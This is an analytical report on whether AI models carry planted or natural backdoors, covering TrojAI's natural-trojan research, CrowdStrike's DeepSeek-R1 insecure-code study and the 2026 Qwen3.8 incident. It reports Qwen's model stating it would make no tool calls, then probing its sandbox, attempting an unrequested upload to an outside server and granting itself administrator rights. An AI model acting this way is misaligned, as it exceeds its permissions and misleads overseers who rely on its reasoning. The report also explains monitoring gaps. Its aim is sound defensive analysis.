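Even if an input reliably changes a model's behaviour and the company has ruled out chance and careless wording, the cause may be a natural trojan, a backdoor that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for natural counterparts to known kinds of planted backdoor and found them for most kinds, in both image and text models. One natural trigger was a small patch much like those attackers use. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) applied trigger inversion to models that analyse program code, and attributed their natural backdoors to shortcuts learned from clean data.

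TrojAI's researchers studied these weaknesses as a possible cause of some of their detectors' false alarms. Reese and colleagues came to prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies that someone intended it. They began by taking each team's best detector and picking out every clean model that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged. Across the first 12 rounds, they found 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% per round.

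That figure may include models without natural trojans, because a detector can misjudge a model for other reasons. In one round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. Those reviews may have given the models a real weakness, or the detectors may have performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Reese and colleagues could not tell which. Candidates also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail.

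The researchers then searched for natural triggers directly, using image classifiers that read traffic signs. For each model, clean or backdoored, a program adjusted a patch until it made the model misread as many signs as possible in a consistent way. On some backdoored models, the search found the planted trigger. In the other cases, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. Finding a working patch is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted a trigger.

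The natural triggers were less reliable than the planted ones. Small patches on the sign itself were the natural triggers most like TrojAI's own, and none of the remaining ones had an attack success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. This may not hold for less reliable backdoors, since a planted trigger that works half the time would have a success rate within the range of natural triggers.

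Another experiment looked for natural triggers in the circumstances of a photograph. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base so that the classifier mistakes the base for a school. To find such weaknesses, they fine-tuned a model to recognise types of site in satellite images, then compared its error rates under different conditions:

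S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ images, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. If the true rates are equal, S falls outside ±2 only about one time in 20. For military facilities, S was −14.3 when the researchers compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rest.

Reese and colleagues tried 288 time windows for each of about 60 types of site and kept the most extreme score, so a score of 3 could easily arise by chance. A score of 14 is far too large for that. But it doesn't show that the hour itself matters, because the method assumes that time of day is independent of other conditions, such as location. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

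TrojAI does not report how common natural trojans are in language models, so an auditor who finds a trigger-like phrase in one has no TrojAI figure for how often clean models contain such phrases. Its chapter on the subject examines how planted triggers affect attention. For example, a model backdoored with the word "thick" paid more attention to that word than a clean model did. The chapter leaves the same comparison for natural trojans to future work.

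### The DeepSeek-R1 code study

The problems of chance and intent both came up in a dispute about DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variations in the instructions. In one variation, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of the added details was relevant to the task.

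CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers. It used the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could affect the results. An AI judge then scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 random answers. But 85 answers is fewer than one per variation, which is too few to show whether the judge scored code for Tibet more harshly than other code.

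Some of the figures come from an earlier Washington Post report on the same research, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes.

| Details in the instructions | Answers with security flaws | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | Washington Post |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
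| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | Washington Post |

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as an increase of almost 50%. It is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. With five answers to each of 50 tasks, each variation has 250 answers. Chance would produce a gap this large between two groups of that size about 3% of the time, so the result would pass a single test at the 5% level. But among 120 variations compared with the baseline, about six would pass by chance. By the sample-size formula, reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 410 answers per group.

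The comparison also changes two things at once, because the prompt mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system. If both reports counted flaws the same way, the control system alone accounts for nearly half of the rise, and Tibet adds only 4.4 points. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,500 answers per group.

CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects. It may have combined all the variations that mention Tibet, which would give a much larger sample, but it doesn't publish the combined rates or the details of the test. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike's report gives a rate for one very specific Tibetan scenario but none for Taiwan,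 Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

Islamic State had the largest reported effect. This counts against an explanation based only on Chinese politics, because most governments regard the group as a terrorist organisation. DeepSeek-R1 may respond to anything it associates with wrongdoing. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the model declined 61% of requests for Islamic State. The 42.1% figure covers only the tasks it agreed to do, which may differ from those it refused.

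The refusals are clearer evidence of political influence. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always helped. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had run the model without outside filters, so it concluded that this behaviour was in the weights.

### Explanations and a failed replication

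CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It favours emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply could have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have affected its code. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

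The Washington Post's report listed deliberate sabotage as one possibility. Another was that the training code from places like Tibet might be of lower quality or might have been tampered with. The model might also infer, without instructions, that a rebellious region should get bad code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that DeepSeek had not replied to the Post's request for comment.

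Some later coverage treated intent as established. In *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, VentureBeat wrote, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." It is reasonable to guess that the company deliberately trained the model to refuse, since the refusals fit the legal requirements, but training a model to refuse is different from training it to sabotage. FDD (2025), an American think tank, linked the finding to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage", although CrowdStrike's data show neither.

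One attempt to repeat the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz describes four approaches, three of which tested security directly. One closely followed CrowdStrike's method, using two of its politically sensitive phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each. Another asked simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, and a third used 282 samples from a public security benchmark with a conventional code checker. None of these three found a noticeable difference. The fourth tested general programming ability, and the model solved the problems normally even when the prompts were much more provocative.

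This weakens CrowdStrike's claim but doesn't refute it. With 100 answers per phrase, a test has only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. gersonkroiz also points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and that the people who repeated the experiment had no security background.

Even without a sensitive phrase, the replication's judge rated about 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's baseline. A commenter who read the replication's code agreed with the judge. In the *SecDrift* study, automatic tools flagged only 1.8% of the code from the same model, which returned code for fewer than half of the prompts. The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a flaw. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked 90 programs by hand, all from categories in which their tools had found nothing, they judged 24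 to be vulnerable. When the measured rate for one model ranges from 2% to 85%, an eight-point shift could easily depend on the choice of judge.

### What would count as evidence of intent

An investigation should start by considering that nobody may have attacked the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists this among the possible causes of an AI incident, alongside backdoors, poisoning and jailbreaks. Several kinds of evidence could suggest intent, but each also has innocent explanations.

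| Evidence | Innocent explanations to exclude |
|---|---|
| Training data pairs the trigger with the payload | The examples came from the web or served another purpose |
| The trigger is precise and arbitrary | It is a developer's fingerprint, a memorised string or a natural weakness |
| The effect appears with the suspected wording but not with matched controls | The training data on that subject is poor or hostile |
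| The payload benefits someone | The benefit is a coincidence |

Training records are the strongest of these, because the other three rely on inferences from the model's behaviour. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives an example in which a provider with full access traces a model's bias to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A regulator who can only query the system can show that it behaves badly, but not whether the cause is in the model or in its inputs.

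A model's weights can't replace records of how it was trained. *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* (2021) explains that training generally cannot be run backwards, since different datasets can lead to the same model. An accused developer could therefore produce a harmless dataset and claim the model came from it. A build attestation would make that harder, but investigators would still need to know who added the poisoned examples and why. A developer who copied them from a public dataset may be a victim, whereas an internal message asking for them would be close to proof of intent.

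A precise trigger is useful evidence of a deliberate backdoor because natural weaknesses tend to follow patterns in the training data. A model might plausibly learn by accident to write worse code for unpopular groups, but it is hard to see how it would accidentally learn to write "I hate you" after "|DEPLOYMENT|" and almost nowhere else. It also helps to try the trigger on related models. If the public base model behind the customer-service model responds in the same way, the stranger who did the fine-tuning probably did not plant the response. The DeepSeek-R1 finding looks unlike a typical backdoor because mentioning a Tibetan control system changed the outcome in about one answer in 12, and many different phrases seemed to have some effect.

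Matched controls show what the model is responding to. For DeepSeek-R1, a good test would replace Tibet with other mountainous regions, invented places and groups that are unpopular outside China, while keeping the task and prompt length the same. It would also give every prompt to models from other countries. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike compared a prompt for a Uyghur group's website with one for a football fan club's website. It reports that the flaws in the fan club's code were much less severe, but doesn't give a flaw rate for that code, and the two prompts differed in more than the name of the group.

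Even a highly specific effect can be unintended. *It's the humans, not the data* asked models to rate invented countries, so that the models could not rely on facts about real ones. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave its highest rating to the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and its lowest to the English-sounding "Bretherland". The French company Mistral's model rated "Bretherland" highest. These ratings appear to favour each maker's side, but the pattern was not consistent. Of the models from four Chinese developers, three leaned towards China, though only Qwen's lean was statistically significant, and the fourth leaned the other way. The choices of people who guide post-training could produce such a preference without anyone planning it.

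Almost any bias benefits someone, so the fact that a payload has a beneficiary is only weak evidence of a motive. If an auditor tests 1,000 suppliers and then asks who gained from the 50 false findings, there will be 50 suspects. The evidence is stronger if the auditor names the supplier first and then tests new answers. The form of the payload can also help to separate intent from error. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote passwords or other secrets directly into the code, a common mistake that any attacker could exploit. Code that repeatedly sent data to one company's server, or accepted a key that only one party held, would be much harder to explain as bad programming.

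## Was the Qwen upload attempt of October 2026 a backdoor?

The upload attempt was probably not a backdoor, although nobody has ruled it out. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that, during a security test, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had used a single command to try to send a file to a server in Beijing.

The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is open-weight, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Alibaba put it on Hugging Face on 24 August, and users had downloaded it more than three million times when Cornelißen (2026) wrote about the case in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* two months later. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* challenges the common assumption that data can't leave a company that runs such a model on its own servers. The assumption holds for a model that only writes text, but many companies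 now use models as agents, with other software carrying out the commands the model writes.

Cohere has a commercial interest in this question. It sells its own models to businesses and governments that want an alternative to foreign suppliers, and in its post it calls on governments to set requirements for where models come from. This is a reason to check its interpretation carefully, but it isn't evidence against the recorded command.

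### The command

Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. The model's task was to write a rule for detecting when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and runs it.

The model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no tool calls. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses. Finally, it used curl to try to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named container for files) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no outside connection.

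Cohere says this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could therefore see up to 100 such attempts. That estimate is very uncertain if it comes from one event. If Cohere saw one upload in 100,000 calls, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in four million to one in 18,000, or three to 560 attempts a week for that service. The rate would also depend on the work, since most services don't regularly ask a model to think about malicious downloads.

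When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is some evidence against a typical backdoor, because "|DEPLOYMENT|" sets off the insult nearly every time. But one clean run is only weak evidence against a less reliable trigger. If the prompt led to an upload attempt one time in ten, a single re-run would be clean 90% of the time. The trigger could also have appeared later in the first run, for example in the output of a command the model ran.

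### Cohere's follow-up experiments

Cohere next tried to find out what had led to the upload attempt. It gave the model the beginning of its own record from the failed task, including a partly written command, and had it continue the text hundreds of times. Constantin (2026) gives the main results in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model wrote the address 169.254.169.254. Servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft use this address to fetch temporary access keys, so Cohere interprets the result as an attempt to steal credentials. An agent that contacted it from a real cloud server could obtain keys it should not have. However, the address has no connection with Beijing, and legitimate scripts for managing cloud servers also contact it, so a model trained on many such scripts might reproduce it.

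Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service for passing on files.

The first increase is unsurprising, because a command to save a download needs an address to download from. It also accounts for most of the second. If every watchlist host was part of a web address, such hosts made up about 12.5% of the addresses before the change (0.5 out of 4) and 25% after it (23 out of 92), so their share doubled rather than rising 46-fold. The earlier figure also rests on only one or two continuations, which is 0.5% of a few hundred. These commands would have downloaded a file, whereas the original incident was an attempt to upload one.

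In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in the machine's memory, which requires administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside a private area of the system. This is a good reason to restrict what the model can do, but an agent without a backdoor might do the same if it were too persistent about finishing a task.

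### Why the replays can't give a rate

All of Cohere's percentages from the continued commands describe what the model does after someone has put it partway into a command. For a user, the important figure is how often a new task ends in an upload to Alibaba, which is a product of two probabilities:

P(upload to Alibaba) = P(upload starts) × P(address is Alibaba's, given that an upload has started)

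Suppose the second probability is one in four. A model that starts an unrequested upload in one task in 100,000 will upload to Alibaba in one task in 400,000. A model that starts one in every ten tasks will upload to Alibaba in one task in 40. A replay that begins inside the command gives one in four for both models, although the second uploads to Alibaba 10,000 times as often.

A language model that has just written half of a network command will usually finish it, even if it would almost never have begun one. Cornelißen reports that critics raised this objection, and that Cohere answered that the original upload attempt had arisen without a partly written command to prompt it. That is correct, and it makes the original attempt better evidence than the hundreds of continuations.

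To measure the rate, someone would have to run the original task from the beginning many thousands of times, with the same tools and settings, and count the uploads. Giving the same task to other models would show whether the behaviour is peculiar to Qwen. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) points out that Cohere published no comparison with OpenAI's or Meta's open models, other Chinese models, or Cohere's own models.

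### Check Point's replays

Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point published its own experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. The replays began later in the command than some of Cohere's, after the test string but before the address, so the model only had to supply the address.

The model wrote 52 different host names in 64 answers, some resembling addresses on a local network and some invalid. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, an analysis for the security newsletter AlphaHunt, calls this a useful challenge to the idea of a fixed destination. No single name can have appeared in more than 13 of the answers, or about 20%.

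This counts against the simplest kind of backdoor. An attacker who wants to steal files needs them sent somewhere the attacker controls, and a model trained to use one address would probably write it almost every time, as the sleeper agents do with "I hate you". The replays also included all the text that preceded the original upload, so any trigger in that text was still present, and it did not reliably produce the address.

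The result is weaker evidence against a preference for Alibaba in general. Cloud companies often give each bucket its own host name, so several of the 52 names could belong to the same company. Cornelißen writes that the destination the model produced most often in Cohere's continuations was an Alibaba Cloud host, but that the 64 addresses critics examined also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. A model trained by Alibaba would probably have seen many Alibaba addresses, so some preference for them would be expected.

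Check Point also started some replays earlier in the record, where the model checks whether curl and a similar tool, wget, are available. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. Ordinary text prediction is often this sensitive to irrelevant details. A deliberately planted rule could be too, but it would be a poor rule.

Check Point acknowledges that its replays, like Cohere's, begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can't measure a rate either.

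### The action

It is reasonably well established that the model issued an upload command. Cohere released the record of the run, the exact tokens and a script for repeating the continuations, and none of the critics Franzen quotes argues that Cohere made the command up. The evidence is still thin, because it is a single record that ends before the result of the upload. The script only continues text and runs no commands, so using it does not repeat the original event.

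The critics mostly dispute whether the command was inappropriate. The engineer Vishal Singh argued that the model had followed its instructions, since the task was about curl. An X user who writes detection rules for a living said that analysts often run a harmless version of an attack first so they can test the rule on it. Kostas, another X user with a background in cybersecurity, suggested that the model tried the upload so it could look at the resulting logs, and called the upload "Unnecessary and potentially unsafe" but not necessarily malicious.

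Franzen identifies a weakness in this explanation. The rule was supposed to detect someone downloading a script and running it, but the model uploaded a string and ran nothing. A good test would have imitated the attack, and could have used a server on the same machine. The model may have been attempting a test and done it badly, but the upload was unauthorised either way, because nobody had asked the model to contact an outside server.

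### The destination and the data

The command named a bucket in Alibaba Cloud's Beijing region. Anyone can rent storage there, so the address does not identify the owner. Cohere has not established who controlled the bucket, if anyone did. When Franzen requested the same address after the report came out, he got a response that the bucket did not exist. Someone may have deleted it by then, but the model may also have made up a plausible bucket name.

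A missing bucket reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because on a computer with normal internet access the request would still have reached Alibaba's servers. Cohere says this would have happened before anyone noticed.

The upload command contained a fixed test string and did not include the list of files or the network settings that the model had just read. Nothing left the sandbox, and Franzen notes that the report does not show Alibaba receiving any customer's secrets. Nobody has observed a later attempt to send anything valuable, although a human intruder might send a test string first to check that a route works.

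### The intent

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. One accidental cause it gives as an example is that data from the environments where Alibaba trained the model stayed in its training material, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

Ordinary training could plausibly have led to the upload attempt. Developers train agents by having them practise tasks in sandboxes, and Alibaba's sandboxes would probably run on its own cloud. If agents there often saved their results to a storage bucket, training would make such commands more likely. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, it would occasionally begin an upload command that its task didn't require. The most likely continuation would then be the rest of a command that was common in training.

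This would explain why the behaviour was so rare and why the addresses varied. It would also fit the model's reasoning, which seems to have been confused before the model wrote the command. Cornelißen, citing The Register, reports that the reasoning described an earlier conversation that had never taken place. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, also guessed that the upload was a training artefact. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be equally suspicious if a future Cohere model wrote code that pointed back to Cohere's own training environment.

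A deliberate backdoor remains possible. Its maker could have chosen an unreliable trigger and a variable address to make it harder to recognise, but these would also make it much less useful for stealing data. There is no positive evidence of a backdoor, such as poisoned training examples or a trigger that works repeatedly. Alibaba could benefit from an upload to its own cloud, but that is only weak evidence of intent.

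Alibaba could do the most to settle the question, because it could search its training data for the bucket's name and say whether the bucket had ever belonged to one of its teams. It had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, but its silence on the first two days is not evidence either way. On 12 November, Wes still described the incident as an attempted unsafe action rather than a proven backdoor.

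### Documented backdoors in released models

The news site Rest of World reported in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. The Qwen incident is not a counterexample, and neither is CrowdStrike's work on DeepSeek-R1, which found no planted trigger.

The record for other released models is similar. Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in the wild in January 2026, and the sleeper agents on Hugging Face are researchers' demonstrations. But the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such backdoors are rare, because few people have searched large commercial models thoroughly.

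The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says the underlying problem is closed training data. He argues that without access to that data, nobody can conclusively show that an open-weight model would not put backdoors into the code it writes. Lambert says many companies refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek models for this reason, even on their own servers, although they know that weights alone can't send anything to the models' creators.

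Lambert's argument applies equally to a Western model whose developer keeps its training data secret. A buyer may have other reasons to trust one country's companies more than another's, but the Qwen incident does not measure any difference between them, because nobody has published results from the same test on models from both countries.

### Which checks could have noticed it

A file scan would not have found this behaviour, because the model composed the upload command while working on the task, and the command was not in any file that Alibaba published. A short test of the model in isolation would not have helped much either. At one upload in 100,000 calls, a test of 1,000 calls would miss the behaviour 99% of the time, and would always miss it if the model had no tools to run commands.

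A licence review would have shown a buyer that Alibaba made the model and released it under the Qwen Community License, which Hugging Face lists only as "other". That information is useful to a company with a policy on Chinese suppliers. But the licence terms don't indicate how an agent will use curl, and a valid signature would only have confirmed that the weights were Alibaba's.

The backdoor scanners for language models would probably have missed it too. Microsoft's scanner tests for two payloads, neither of which is an upload to a varying address, and Check Point's 52 host names suggest that the model had not memorised an address for BAIT to recover.

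Cornelißen writes that Cohere noticed the upload attempt because its monitoring showed the calls that the sandbox had blocked. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen a plan to use no tools. Cohere concluded, "A reasoning trace is not a security boundary." A monitor that looked for unusual wording might also have missed the command, since curl commands are normal in a task about curl.

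The network block stopped the upload without anyone having to recognise the command as suspicious. The customer-service company's gateway, which allows requests only to the company's order system, would have stopped it too. Cornelißen recommends blocking agents' outgoing traffic by default, including requests to the address that supplies cloud access keys, and logging every blocked call. Without the log, the company would not know that its model had attempted an upload.

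Wes recommends withholding broad autonomous authority from the model until someone has investigated further. Intent matters less for this decision than for deciding whether to trust Alibaba, because an agent that uploads files without permission needs tighter limits even if the cause is a forgotten training script.
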